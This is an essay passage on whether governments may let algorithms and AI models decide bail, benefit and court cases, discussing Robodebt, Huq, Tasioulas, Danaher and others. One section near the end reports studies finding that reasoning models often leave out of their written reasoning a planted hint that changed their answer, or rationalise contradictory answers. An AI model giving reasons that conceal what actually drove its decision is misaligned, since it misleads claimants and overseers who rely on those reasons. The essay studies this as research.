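There is also evidence that judges generalise rather crudely. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 22,361 bail decisions in Harris County, Texas. They tried to reproduce the decisions of each of 21 magistrates with a small decision tree, which is a short series of questions about recorded facts such as age and earlier warrants. For 17 of the magistrates, a tree at most five questions deep matched at least 85 per cent of their decisions.

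That figure overstates how mechanical the magistrates were. The researchers first removed the cases that none of their good trees could predict, about 18 per cent of the total. A tree that matches 85 per cent of the rest, and none of the removed cases, matches only about 70 per cent of all decisions.

The researchers read the records of a hundred of the removed cases and found form errors, facts about other counties that the data lacked, and details the magistrate had learned but nobody had coded. In one pair of cases, the data recorded the same class of family assault. One man had slammed a car door on a woman's ankle, and the magistrate released him without requiring a cash deposit. The other had repeatedly punched his wife and hit their three-month-old baby, and he didn't get those terms. Manchanda and colleagues treat all the removed cases as noise, which is reasonable if the aim is to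 find each magistrate's usual rule. But a court that replaced the magistrates with those rules would treat the two men alike.

Schauer's reply therefore defeats the strong claim that a just decision-maker must not generalise, but not the weaker claim that she must be able to take account of facts nobody listed in advance. Unlike the points table, an official who learns about Hale's son can draw on what she knows about parents, even though nobody designing a disability form thought to ask about children.

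### What else discretion lets in

Officials who are free to consider anything may consider things they shouldn't. In the Texas study, whether a defendant was African American was among the fifteen most important variables for predicting the decisions of 12 of the 21 magistrates. This doesn't prove prejudice, since race may be correlated with something missing from the data. The researchers also matched similar cases and found that a single magistrate decided them alike 76 per cent of the time, but two different magistrates did so only about 55 per cent of the time. Because the magistrates used their discretion differently, a defendant's freedom depended partly on which of them decided the case.

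Solove and Matsumi reply that inconsistent bias does less harm than consistent bias. Suppose one official in five refuses claimants with foreign names. Such a claimant who appeals to another official, chosen at random, has only a 4 per cent chance of facing a prejudiced official both times. If the department replaces its officials with software that has the same prejudice, it will refuse all these claimants, and will do so again on appeal if it uses the same software. But a researcher can test the software by changing the names on a thousand forms and running them again, which is much harder to do with officials. Consistent bias is therefore worse while it lasts but easier to find and remove, provided that somebody has access to the system and tests it.

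Immanuel Kant had a different objection to equity. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he imagined a servant whose agreed wages have lost much of their value by the end of the year because the currency has depreciated. Paying him only the agreed sum seems unfair, but the contract doesn't mention depreciation. A judge who awarded more would have no definite terms to enforce, and would be forcing the master to pay what he had never agreed to. Kant concluded that courts must not hear appeals to equity, which he called "a mute divinity."

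Kant's objection has less force against a benefits department than it first appears to. He allowed a judge to listen to equity where the judge's own rights are at stake, and gave the example of the crown compensating people for losses they suffered in its service. Similarly, he thought a ruler could properly show mercy only for crimes against himself. The principle seems to be that we may be generous only with what is ours. When a department pays Hale or writes off a debt, it gives up its own claim and takes nothing from another private person. Taxpayers bear the cost, though, so an official still needs authority from the legislature, which could provide it by letting her make exceptions.

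A department might try to avoid the choice by automating ordinary claims and sending unusual ones to a person. *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and the Law* suggests that machines may eventually be able to do this sorting. Software can already flag an unusual combination of answers, such as a severe spinal condition in a professional dancer. But Hale's answers are ordinary, so the system would not flag her claim. The department could let claimants ask for a person, which would help those who know that their circumstances matter and have the energy to explain them. Australia's experience shows that relying on claimants to correct a department's mistakes can go very badly.

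### Robodebt

Australia's unemployment benefit depends on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office gave the benefits agency annual totals. Under the Robodebt scheme, which began with a pilot in 2015, a computer compared those totals with the earnings that people had reported. If they differed, the agency asked the person to explain the difference, sometimes for wages earned years before. When someone didn't reply or couldn't find the old payslips, the system spread the annual figure evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt.

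Take someone who earned 26,000 dollars in half a year, or 2,000 a fortnight, and lawfully claimed benefit in the other half while earning nothing. Spread over 26 fortnights, her income appears to be 1,000 dollars in every one of them. Suppose, to simplify the real rules, that the benefit is 500 dollars a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above 100. An income of 1,000 dollars would reduce it by 450, to 50 dollars. She received 500 dollars in each of 13 fortnights, so her apparent debt is

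13 × (500 − 50) = 5,850 dollars

In fact she owes nothing.

Averaging gives the right answer if earnings are steady. Under these simplified rules, it also works for someone who claimed all year and always earned between 100 and 1,100 dollars a fortnight, because each extra dollar reduces her benefit by 50 cents no matter when she earns it. It is unreliable for people who move in and out of work, who are also the most likely to need unemployment benefit for part of a year.

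The government conceded in court in November 2019 that averaged income alone could not establish a debt. When the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least 1.7 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people and had collected about 751 million of it. In July 2023, a Royal Commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It also found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might be inconsistent with the law, and that the proposal put to cabinet left out their warning.

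Robodebt is a poor example of the problem Aristotle described, though critics often cite it to show what happens when nobody exercises judgment. The law already dealt correctly with uneven earnings by requiring the agency to assess income fortnight by fortnight, so nobody needed an exception. The miscalculation was a fault of human policy, because officials had replaced this rule with a false assumption. A clerk with a calculator and the same instructions would have produced the same debts. Software that applied the law to actual payslips would have calculated the debts correctly.

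Removing people from the process made the damage much worse, and the commission considered it a key factor in the harm. Staff had previously investigated about 20,000 of these mismatches a year, often contacting employers to find out when someone had worked. By late 2016 the automated scheme was sending about 20,000 letters a week. The slow human process had caught some errors and limited how many people a bad assumption could affect.

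From March 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, including the law professor Terry Carney, noticed the error and ruled that averaging did not prove a debt. These rulings were unpublished, and the department didn't appeal against them but kept averaging for more than two years. The tribunal helped claimants who appealed, but many others paid. Judgment in individual cases can't repair a policy if the people responsible for it ignore the rulings.

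### Letters instead of forms

The argument from individual justice is strongest against systems with a fixed list of inputs, so language models weaken it. A model could take account of Hale's son if she mentioned him in a letter. Binns could still object that the model's response comes from patterns in what other people wrote. Schauer's reply weakens this objection, since an official's response also comes from experience of other people.

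A letter contains only what its writer thought to include, and Hale may not realise that her son is relevant to a claim about her spine. A good official would ask why she doesn't take the medication, but a chatbot could ask that too, so the risk of such omissions is more a reason to design the system well than to use a person.

Giving a model authority to make exceptions is riskier. The department would have to instruct it to depart from the regulations when applying them would defeat their purpose. If the model got that purpose wrong, it might make the same bad exception for everyone who wrote a similar letter. Claimants would also learn which letters succeed and copy them. Officials face this problem too, but an official who suspects a copied story can telephone the claimant's doctor.

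In Posner and Saran's war crimes experiment, whether the defendant was sympathetic had almost no effect on GPT-4o's decisions. A developer could probably make a newer model more lenient, and it might then suspend the sentence of the man with cancer. If mercy is valuable only for its effects, that would be enough, because he would go home whether a person or a model made the decision. But compassion is one of the usual reasons for mercy, and Solove and Matsumi argue that an algorithm can at most mimic emotion. The man might care whether anyone with power over him had felt compassion for him.

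## Is a person entitled to have a human decide their case?

Eugene Volokh has argued, in effect, that nobody is entitled to have a human decide their case. In "Chief Justice Robots" (2019), he would test a program by whether its written opinions persuade expert readers as well as a judge's do. He says a program that passed could in principle replace judges, however it worked inside. Tasioulas quotes his slogan, "what matters is the result, not the process".

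We normally care whether a judge keeps her oath and feels responsible for her decisions. Volokh regards these as means to fair and sound results at a reasonable cost, so he thinks a program that achieved such results without them would give litigants everything they need. He also accepts that the program might not really follow legal rules, as long as its decisions fit them.

Suppose the department's new system refuses Ruth Hale's claim and gives written reasons that a panel of welfare lawyers can't fault. If Volokh is right, she has received everything she is entitled to, and the reservation claim is false.

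### Does it matter how a court decides?

Tasioulas answers Volokh by focusing on the rule of law, where machines look strongest. He leaves out equity and mercy and uses a narrow sense of the term, which requires laws to be public, clear and stable, and officials to apply the laws they have announced. Software that never gets tired or takes a bribe seems well suited to applying announced laws. For Tasioulas, it matters that officials apply the announced law because people can step back from their impulses, weigh the reasons for and against an action, and act on their conclusion. Someone who reads the law and plans around it is using that capacity, and an official who then ignores the law makes that planning worthless. If the rule of law exists to respect this capacity, the way an official reaches a decision may matter as well as whether the decision fits the law.

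Tasioulas borrows an analogy from Plato's *Laws*. A slave doctor rushes from patient to patient, prescribing what has worked before and explaining nothing. A free doctor discusses the illness with the patient, learns from him, and treats him only once he agrees. Tasioulas compares the slave doctor to a system trained on past cases. The analogy doesn't quite separate the value of the process from the value of its results, because one of Plato's speakers adds that the slave doctor's method makes patients more hostile, which presumably makes them harder to cure. But many people would want the free doctor even if both doctors prescribed the same treatment.

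Tasioulas thinks machine judges would deprive litigants of an adequate explanation. Nobody may know why a neural network reached its decision, or the explanation may be too technical for the person it affects. It may also be the wrong kind of explanation. One network learned to tell wolves from huskies by checking for snow in the photograph. A program called Lex Machina apparently predicts the outcome of American patent suits better than patent lawyers do, using facts such as the names of the judges and law firms. If a court used it to decide cases, a company could lose because of the law firm it hired, which is not a valid legal reason. Finally, a machine might write an excellent legal justification afterwards that had no part in producing the decision, which Tasioulas calls "fool's gold". Volokh saw this difficulty and asked only for reasons that support the result, not for the reasons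 why the machine reached it.

Tasioulas also thinks it matters that a judge is answerable for her decision. She commits herself to applying the law and to a particular verdict, so the losing side can hold her to both. The psychologist Mandeep Dhami reported that offenders she had worked with preferred a human judge even though they knew a human might make more mistakes. Dhami herself would prefer the algorithm. Tasioulas grants that somebody is always answerable for software too, because people design it and choose to use it. But he points out that designers answer for a whole system to everyone it affects, while a judge answers for one decision to the person in front of her.

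His remaining point is that the citizen and the judge have a reciprocal relationship. Both guide their conduct by the same law, and each can recognise that the other does. A trial makes this visible, because the parties argue about what the law required and the judge has to show that she considered their arguments.

The worry about explanation depends on the technology, and it hardly applies to a points table that the department publishes. Answerability and reciprocity would still be missing, because a points table can't make commitments. So Tasioulas uses a claim about what machines can't do to show that something would be missing from the relationship between the claimant and the authority even if the results were perfect.

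Critics can say that Tasioulas compares machines with ideal judges. Plenty of real judges rationalise their decisions afterwards, and many officials can't be reached by telephone. He replies that human judges could at least live up to the ideal, so it is reasonable to hope that they will. This does little for Hale if the official who could have read her letter never does, and it seems more like a reason to reform the office than to leave it alone. Tasioulas also accepts that better results may sometimes outweigh the values he describes, and wants to weigh them case by case. If a right is supposed to withstand ordinary gains in speed and accuracy, he is defending something weaker than a right.

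### Someone responsible, who could be in your place

Pasquale (2019), in *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines*, ties legitimacy more closely to people, arguing that due process depends on communication between persons and that a responsible person must put the reasons for a legal decision into words. His example of pure automation is a red-light camera that fines a motorist and takes the money from her bank account, with no appeal. Pasquale objects that this only moves responsibility from judges and lawyers to programmers, who don't have to explain themselves to the motorist, though enthusiasts might admire it as law without human bias.

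Part of Pasquale's argument is dated. He contrasts flexible legal language with computer code, which is meant to eliminate ambiguity, but language models can now handle ambiguous prose. His requirement that somebody be responsible for the prose doesn't depend on that contrast. He doesn't apply the requirement equally strictly everywhere. He is happy for a chatbot to issue fishing licences, and he observes that the worse people currently do a job, the better a robot looks in comparison. But a fishing licence can matter a great deal to someone who fishes for a living, so the kind of document doesn't reliably indicate how much is at stake.

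In "Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment" (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson give a different reason for wanting a person to decide. They argue that in a liberal democracy, people who pass certain judgments should themselves be open to the same kind of judgment. A judge who sends a man to prison could one day stand trial under the same law. A machine cannot be imprisoned, so it would not meet this condition however wise it became.

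This argument explains why a machine could never hold the office in its own right, which the comparison with jury service did not. It also doesn't depend on the judge feeling sympathy, so evidence that judges are often cold doesn't refute it.

But many roles are hardly reversible even among people. An asylum official is usually a citizen of the country she works for, so nobody there will ever decide whether to deport her to a war. A well-paid judge is very unlikely to face eviction. The principle gives poor litigants very little if it requires only a bare possibility that the judge could end up in their position, but it would disqualify many judges if it required a real risk. It works best for criminal juries, whose members come from the same public as the defendant, and reasonably well for disability benefits, since any official could injure her spine.

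### Huq's case against the right

Aziz Huq makes the most thorough argument against a right to have a human decide one's case. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he considers four possible justifications for such a right and rejects them all. He discusses only decisions that a government makes in large numbers, with plenty of past data and a measurable outcome to predict. These include bail decisions and many decisions in the welfare system.

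Huq begins by asking what a right to a human decision could mean. People design the systems, so every machine decision already involves people. If any human involvement were enough, every system would satisfy the right, and the right would be worthless. He concludes that people who claim the right must want a person to act after the machine has classified somebody. Without a good reason for that timing, he thinks, the demand is little more than an "aesthetic preference".

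Huq questions opacity as a reason for a right to a human decision because he doubts that machines are generally harder to understand than people. We can't see into other people's minds either, but we manage by guessing what they think and asking them questions. Courts have elaborate rules for testing what witnesses say, which suggests that human testimony isn't transparent. Investigators can also make machines easier to understand by starting with a simpler type of model, keeping records that nobody can alter unnoticed, or changing one fact in an application and running it again to see whether the decision changes.

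This comparison is convincing about prediction. But Huq treats opacity as a question of how much we can find out, and Tasioulas replies that what we find out also matters. Even a complete explanation of the husky detector would show that it relies on snow in the picture, which is irrelevant to whether the animal is a husky.

#### Accuracy

Huq first considers the argument from accuracy. American courts don't recognise a personal right to a correct decision. They require a process that keeps the risk of error acceptably low across many cases, and Huq thinks a machine will often do this better for the tasks he has in mind. A study he cites of domestic violence arraignments estimated that machine forecasts could halve reoffending among the people released, from 20 per cent to 10. This was a projection from past cases, so it has the same weakness as the New York bail simulation. Huq's general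 point still holds, because an argument from accuracy supports only the performance claim.

#### Taking part and giving reasons

People may also want to take part in decisions about them, whether or not this changes the result. American law seems to recognise this, since a criminal defendant may represent herself even if a lawyer would do better. But Huq reads the rule as protecting her choice of who speaks for her, and notes that most defendants choose a lawyer and say little. He is also wary of appeals to dignity. A survey published in 2011 found that the American Supreme Court used the word in five senses, and a human decision may be less dignified than an automated one. A claimant has to describe her failings to a powerful stranger, who may be in a hurry or dislike her. Some users of the therapy chatbot Woebot found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged.

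He is right that an interview can be humiliating, but this seems a better argument for giving claimants a choice than for removing the interviewer. Hale might be relieved not to discuss her son with a stranger, while another mother might feel that nobody had listened until she talked to a person.

Taking part in a decision also lets people supply information. Huq discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whose case appears in a book by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Taylor was refused housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the mistake came to light only because one conscientious official looked into it. This is the strongest example in favor of a right to a human decision, and Huq gives it more attention than anything else.

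Huq objects that a right has to be judged by all the cases it affects. If anyone the machine refuses can go to a human reviewer, some will be people it wrongly refused, like Taylor, and others will be people it correctly refused, whom Huq calls the Elizabeth Taylors. He expects appeals to depend more on money and education than on merit, and reviewers can't always tell the two groups apart.

In an invented example, a department refuses 1,000 people, 40 of them wrongly. Half of those 40 appeal (20 people), as do a tenth of the 960 people refused correctly (96 people). If the reviewer decides 80 per cent of each group's appeals correctly, she corrects 16 mistakes and makes about 19 new ones, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 40 to about 43. If she decides 90 per cent correctly, she corrects 18 and makes about 10, and the number falls to about 32.

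So Huq is right that an appeal to a person can add errors even if only refused claimants may use it. But the result depends on how good the reviewer is, who appeals, and how bad each kind of error is. If wrongly refusing a disabled person is twice as bad as paying someone who doesn't qualify, even the weaker reviewer does more good than harm. Huq supports his view with studies in which probation officers made risk scores less accurate by changing them, and with federal sentencing, where differences between judges nearly doubled in some districts after the guidelines became advisory in 2005. This evidence all comes from criminal cases, and wider differences between judges aren't necessarily errors.

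Huq adds that extra facts often can't matter, because the law has already fixed which facts count. For example, a driver doing 70 in a 50 zone gains nothing by explaining that the road was empty. Where extra facts do matter, Huq would rather improve the data than help people one at a time, which may delay improving the data.

Hale's claim is difficult for both arguments. The regulations don't settle whether her reason for refusing treatment counts, so it may well be relevant. The department can't add a question about children until somebody notices that it needs one. Huq allows that individual cases, along with audits, may help diagnose a faulty system. But an audit that checks the system against the facts it recorded would probably miss her son, so complaints like hers are more important than he suggests.

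He would tell Taylor that an error alone doesn't show that the state has wronged her. Criminal courts convict on proof beyond reasonable doubt, so we accept in advance that they will sometimes convict innocent people. On his view, she can properly ask whether the system that classified her was flawed. This seems to dismiss her complaint too quickly. If a prisoner proves his innocence, nobody thinks it is a good answer to tell him that the trial system is sound on average.

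#### Reasoned and individual treatment

Huq then considers whether the state owes people reasoned decisions. He observes that it often gives no reasons, as when legislatures pass laws without justifying them or the Supreme Court turns away most appeals without saying why. He also thinks that a machine's reasons lie in its designers' choices, and that reasons written into code are harder to twist afterwards than a judge's. That may be true of a hand-written rule, but the designers of a trained network chose a target and a method, and neither is a reason for refusing Hale in particular.

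On individual treatment, he mostly agrees with Schauer that everybody relies on generalisations, but he distinguishes predicting what someone will do from establishing what she has done. Suppose nine in ten claimants with a certain pattern of bank deposits have hidden wages, and the department penalises everyone with that pattern. An honest claimant with the same deposits pays the penalty too, so the penalty gives people like her no reason to be honest. A payslip is better evidence because it would have shown something different if she had been honest.

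Huq accepts this, but says that deterrence is the state's interest, not the accused woman's, and that governments mostly use machine learning for predictions. Neither reply seems strong enough. The woman has her own complaint, since the department is calling her a fraud because of what other people did. Benefits agencies also make many claims about the past, as the Robodebt letters did. So there is a fairly good case that an authority may not penalise a person for past conduct on statistics alone. But that limits officials as much as machines, so it doesn't entitle her to a human decision either.

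#### Wider effects

His last group of arguments concerns society as a whole. Machine learning needs large amounts of data and computing power, so it may shift power from everyone else to governments and big companies. Human judges may also keep the law open to revision, because they develop it as they decide cases. Huq shares some of these concerns but doubts that an individual right is the remedy, since people already have rights over their personal data and give it away for very little. He would prefer to break up concentrations of power directly, or to build the capacity for revision into some other institution. This is persuasive up to a point, because it is odd to rely on appeals by scattered claimants to prevent a harm to a whole society.

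### A right to a better machine

In place of the right he rejects, Huq tentatively proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". Statisticians call a score calibrated if its predicted percentages match the actual rates, so that police re-arrest about thirty of every hundred people given a 30 per cent chance of re-arrest. Calibration alone is a weak requirement, because if 30 per cent of all defendants are re-arrested, a score that gives everybody 30 per cent is calibrated but useless for telling them apart. Huq would also require the system to avoid flawed training data, meet the industry's usual performance standards, and respect due process, privacy and equality. He says the details need more work.

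Such a right would be awkward to use. Hale knows about her own claim, but she would have to prove something about thousands of others that she can't see. If she won, the department might add a question to the form, which would help later claimants but not Hale herself unless the court also ordered a fresh decision. Still, a lawsuit that made the department fix the form could do more good than a hundred successful appeals, and a right to a human decision wouldn't require anyone to fix it.

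Huq is closer to his opponents than this suggests. In the introduction to *A Right to a Human Decision*, he writes that machines should not make "ethical or otherwise morally charged judgments". He thinks many questions in civil and criminal trials call for such judgments, including some that look purely factual. He also opposes using machines where nobody can measure the outcome well, and mentions critics who say that a teacher's contribution or a defendant's propensity to violence can't be measured properly.

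But Huq's reason for the exclusion is technical. In 2020 he saw no prospect of machine learning answering ethical questions in the foreseeable future, so the exclusion would apply "until it is possible to settle morals by machine". That is a capacity claim. Language models now routinely answer ethical questions, and some people find the answers sensible. If an answer as good as a judge's is enough, the exclusion will shrink as the models improve, and Huq's position will end up close to Volokh's. Otherwise, he needs one of the arguments he rejected.

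It is also hard to draw the line where he wants it. He counts welfare decisions as suitable for machines, and most of them probably are, but an ordinary benefit claim raised the ethical question of whether a mother had a good enough reason to refuse a sedative.

In *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, endorses Huq's conclusion. He thinks people should insist on the better decision, whether a person or a machine makes it, and that some may eventually claim a right to have a machine decide. He points out that claimants can wait years for an official, who may then treat them perfunctorily. He adds that people who have used eBay's automated dispute system are reportedly more likely to return than customers who never had a dispute.

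Almost anyone could accept a right to a better decision, because "better" leaves the main disagreement open. Coglianese seems to mean more accurate, faster and less biased. Tasioulas could reply that a decision is better in one respect if somebody is answerable for it. They would then have to argue about how many extra mistakes, or months of waiting, that answerability is worth.

### What people think is fair

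Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia ran two experiments for "Having Your Day in Robot Court" (2022) and found that people considered a proceeding less fair when the judge was a machine rather than a human. The gap narrowed when the machine gave the parties a hearing and its decision was easier to interpret, and under some conditions people rated the machine as no less fair. People seemed to prefer human judges mainly because they believed humans would be more accurate and consider the case more thoroughly. Doubts about whether the machine would let people speak or understand their point of view mattered less.

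Gizem Yalcin and colleagues found something similar in two experiments with 1,822 people in total, reported in "Perceptions of Justice by Algorithms". Participants accepted that an algorithm would be cheaper and faster, but they trusted human judges more and were more willing to go to court when the judge was human. Their trust in the algorithm was especially low for emotionally complicated cases. In a later survey by Dovilė Barysė and Roee Sarel, people thought it fairer for courts to use algorithms for gathering information than at other stages of a case.

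These people were reading about imaginary cases, and presumably few of them had ever used a machine judge, so the results are a poor guide to how claimants would react after ten years of using one. Huq expects that what seems dehumanising now will seem ordinary to our children.

A better forecast still wouldn't settle the moral question. People who object to machine judges because they expect more mistakes should drop the objection if the machines turn out to be more accurate. The Robot Court results suggest that much of the preference for human judges rests on this expectation, which weakens the appeal to public opinion in support of the reservation claim. People can also want things that harm them. Huq describes how, in 2018, pressure from residents led the city of Flint, Michigan, to give up a very effective program for finding defective water pipes and return to a much less effective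 human method. Even if everybody came to like machine judges, the state might still owe people a human one, just as a population that had grown used to secret trials would still have a claim to open ones.

The psychologist Tom Tyler has argued that people are more likely to obey the law when they think officials have treated them fairly, though Huq notes that other researchers have challenged the evidence. If Tyler is right, a government has a practical reason to avoid courts that people resent, even if the resentment is mistaken. But it could respond by explaining the machine better or adding a hearing.

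### Can a machine give its reasons?

In 2019, Volokh's opinion-writing program was a thought experiment. Now any department can have a language model write a page of reasons for each refusal. Whether that page meets the demand for reasons depends partly on whether it describes what produced the decision.

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested this in "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer, then checked whether the models' written reasoning mentioned the hint when it had changed their answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent. In the rest, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer but no sign of the hint that had led to it.

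Iván Arcuschin and colleagues tested this without hints in "Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful" (2025). They asked models whether one thing was larger or later than another, then separately asked the same question with the two things swapped. Sometimes a model answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. The rate of such rationalisation was 13 per cent for GPT-4o mini, a small model, but only 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length first.

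The two results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet are very different because the tests measure different things. A model may rarely contradict itself and still fail to mention an influence that someone has planted. Companies have since replaced all these models, so the percentages don't measure how a department's current system behaves. They do show that fluency isn't evidence that a model's reasoning is honest, and that departments would have to test each new model.

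People fail such tests too. In a 1970s experiment, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the right. When asked why, they talked about the quality, and none mentioned the position. A judge who is harsher with defendants she finds unattractive probably won't mention it in her ruling either, and may not know she does it. If reasons count only when they fully describe what caused the decision, the reasons given in many human rulings don't count.

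Hale may want the reasons so that she can challenge the refusal. For that, it doesn't matter much who or what wrote the page, provided that the department has to stand by it. If the stated reason is that she could take the drug safely, she can send the tribunal a letter from her doctor. But if the model really refused her because her letter was badly spelled, she could win on the point about the drug, and the department could rerun the claim and get another refusal with a different argument. To find the real reason, the tribunal would need to have the claim rerun with the spelling corrected, which is Huq's kind of test. Such a test could often reveal more about the model than it could about an official. But the tribunal would have to suspect the spelling first, and the written reasons wouldn't point to it.

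She may also want to know that somebody considered her argument, so it matters a great deal where the page came from. If Tasioulas is right, a paragraph about her son's seizures shows respect for her only if her argument could have affected the decision. The spelling test can show whether it could have, so a well-tested model might meet this part of his requirement. But no test could make the model answerable for the paragraph. For that, an official would have to adopt the reasons as her own, and she could hardly do so honestly without thinking about the claim.

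The administrative law scholar Bridget Dooling argues that officials who have a duty to give reasons may not outsource writing them. This rule is attractive partly because writing helps people find out what they think. An official who tries to explain why Hale counts as able to walk two hundred metres, when Hale would have to sedate herself to do it, may find that she can't explain it and change her mind. If she asks a model to justify the refusal, she will probably get a competent paragraph and never discover the problem.

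However, judges have long let their clerks draft opinions, and agencies send out thousands of standard letters. Perhaps whether the official decides before the draft is written matters more than who writes it. A judge who reaches a decision, tells her clerk why, and corrects the draft has done the thinking, and so has an official who does the same with a language model. An official who receives the decision and the reasons together, and only has to sign, may not have. Even so, making officials write every letter themselves would be expensive, and they would learn nothing from explaining yet again that an applicant missed the deadline. A department could require officials to write their own letters only for claims like Hale's, where the claimant gives a reason that the rules don't already answer.

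## Can government be legitimate if machines decide?

Suppose a retired benefits official hears about Ruth Hale's claim from a neighbour, works out correctly that she qualifies, and sends her an award letter on old department paper. The letter has no force because he no longer has the right to decide. If a tribunal wrongly refused her claim, its ruling would stand until a higher court overturned it. Political philosophers call an authority legitimate when it has the right to exercise power over people. On the usual view, people should comply with its decisions even when some are mistaken.

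Danaher (2016), in *The Threat of Algocracy*, rejects the view that legitimacy depends only on results, because it could justify cruelty to witnesses if cruelty produced more accurate verdicts. He also rejects the view that only procedure matters, because a respectful procedure can reliably lead to terrible decisions. If both matter, a machine's accuracy is a reason to let it decide, but not a sufficient one.

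### Grounds that citizens can know

Software most obviously threatens the requirement of publicity, which is that citizens must be able to find out and contest the grounds on which an authority rules them. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that publicity is part of what authority is. On his account, an official's authority over you depends partly on your knowing, or reasonably believing, that she has it. If a stranger in ordinary clothes orders you out of your car, she may really be a police officer, but she has no authority to command you until she shows you some identification.

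Lazar concludes that officials owe explanations first to the political community, and only second, if at all, to the person affected. They don't have to explain every decision, but they must be able to explain their decisions in general, or give others the material to do so. According to *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), which summarises his position, the public needs to know not only the decision rule but also whether the training data are suitable evidence, whether the process is robust, and whether the system reaches the right decisions for the right reasons. Hale's department could meet much of this requirement by letting journalists and opposition politicians test its system, even if Hale herself never received a good explanation. Lazar's condition therefore rules out automated systems only if they are opaque, and it would also rule out an office of human officials who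 worked from secret guidance.

Ludvig Beckman, Jonas Hultin Rosenberg and Karim Jebari require more of each decision. They draw on the political philosopher Thomas Christiano, who argues that people disagree about justice and tend to misjudge one another's interests, so they must be able to see that the state treats them as equals. An official decision therefore needs reasons that connect the law to the facts of the case, and the people affected need access to those reasons.

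Machine learning has trouble meeting both requirements. It offers a statistic about similar people rather than a reason that concerns the particular claimant. Access is also difficult because the network itself is hard to understand, researchers don't fully understand why training works as well as it does, and the company that owns the system may keep it secret.

Even so, they accept machine learning in public decisions if the authority introduces it openly and for stated reasons, and if the bodies that hear appeals don't use it. They also see no loss when a machine takes over a step that no one explained before, such as matching a driver's face to the photograph on her licence.

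The condition about introducing the system openly looks too weak by their own standard. A parliament could debate the matter in public and then vote to award disability benefits by lottery, and the reason for refusing Hale would still have nothing to do with her. A lottery is defensible for places at a popular school, where many applicants have equally good claims, but under disability law some claimants qualify and others don't. Legitimacy therefore has to depend mostly on the appeal, and Robodebt showed that a tribunal's rulings may do little for people who never appeal.

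### Algocracy

Danaher uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit what people in the system can do. He takes the word from the sociologist A. Aneesh, who contrasted algocracies with markets, where prices guide people, and bureaucracies, where rules do. Danaher's concern is that people may become unable to follow the reasoning behind public decisions, which could happen without a computer seizing power. He sets aside the worry that governments collect data covertly, which is a matter of privacy.

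Danaher models his argument on David Estlund's discussion of epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. If good outcomes made rule legitimate, and some group reliably knew how to reach them, that group should apparently be in charge. Estlund resists this conclusion because everyone else is entitled to reasons they can understand and accept. Danaher replaces the wise group with accurate software. He argues that legitimate procedures must let people take part in and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms reduces both participation and understanding.

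One of Danaher's examples is an Amazon warehouse where software puts each item wherever there is shelf space, so that very different products sit side by side. This saves space and time, and the workers know why the company does it, but they can't find anything without the software's directions. He thinks a state could end up in the same position by adopting one useful system after another. Citizens would need to know more than that the tax office's software picks out likely evaders. They would need to be able to examine and criticise the factors it uses, though not every detail of the code.

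Participation requires more than publicity. A published points table is easy to understand, but claimants can't take part in the decision if no official will listen to an argument about it. Danaher says much less about what participation requires than about opacity, so his argument mainly concerns opaque systems. He regards the loss of comprehension and participation as serious, but he wants it weighed against the benefits of these systems and doesn't propose banning them. Tax software, for example, can recover money that pays for public services, and a carefully built system might treat minorities more fairly than prejudiced officials do.

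Danaher is pessimistic about reducing the harm. Human reviewers can't help much if they don't understand the system, and if only specialists understand it, citizens have to defer to the specialists. He also considered giving everyone a personal AI assistant that could explain the state's algorithms. Hale can now do something like this by pasting her refusal into a chatbot. Danaher objected that people would depend on whoever built the assistant, and that they might simply defer to it, as the human members of successful human-computer chess teams had learned to do. Both objections still apply, but Hale only needs to find one bad reason in her letter, and a chatbot may well be good enough for that even if she never understands the whole system.

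### Somebody to stand behind the decision

A transparent machine would satisfy Lazar but might not satisfy Chesterman (2022). His *All Rise for the Honourable Robot Judge?* begins with a promotional video from the Internet Court in Hangzhou, China, in which an avatar in judge's robes asks a defendant whether he objects to the evidence. Chinese courts also use software that warns judges when a proposed ruling departs too far from earlier ones.

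Chesterman objects that a system trained on past rulings turns deciding into predicting. Even if software forecasts that a tribunal would refuse 80 per cent of claims like Hale's, nobody has yet refused hers. He thinks legitimacy requires a process that connects the use of discretion to a being who can weigh uncertain values and take responsibility for the result. Publishing the code wouldn't meet this requirement, which resembles Tasioulas's idea of answerability.

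But he applies it narrowly. He accepts that many decisions might properly go to machines, and reserves only the "final exercise of discretion", which he thinks we should hand over only if we are also prepared to hand over political control. He doesn't make clear whether "final" means the last step in every case or only the last appeal. If he means the last appeal, a department could automate all its initial decisions, and his position would be close to that of Beckman and his co-authors.

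### The non-delegable core and a parking fine

Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, try to identify the decisions a state may never hand over to machines. Their "non-delegable core" consists of any decision that determines fundamental rights, exercises coercive power, has irreversible consequences, or requires moral judgment about a context that nobody could fully specify in advance. They hold that a person must take part in making these decisions, however capable the machine is.

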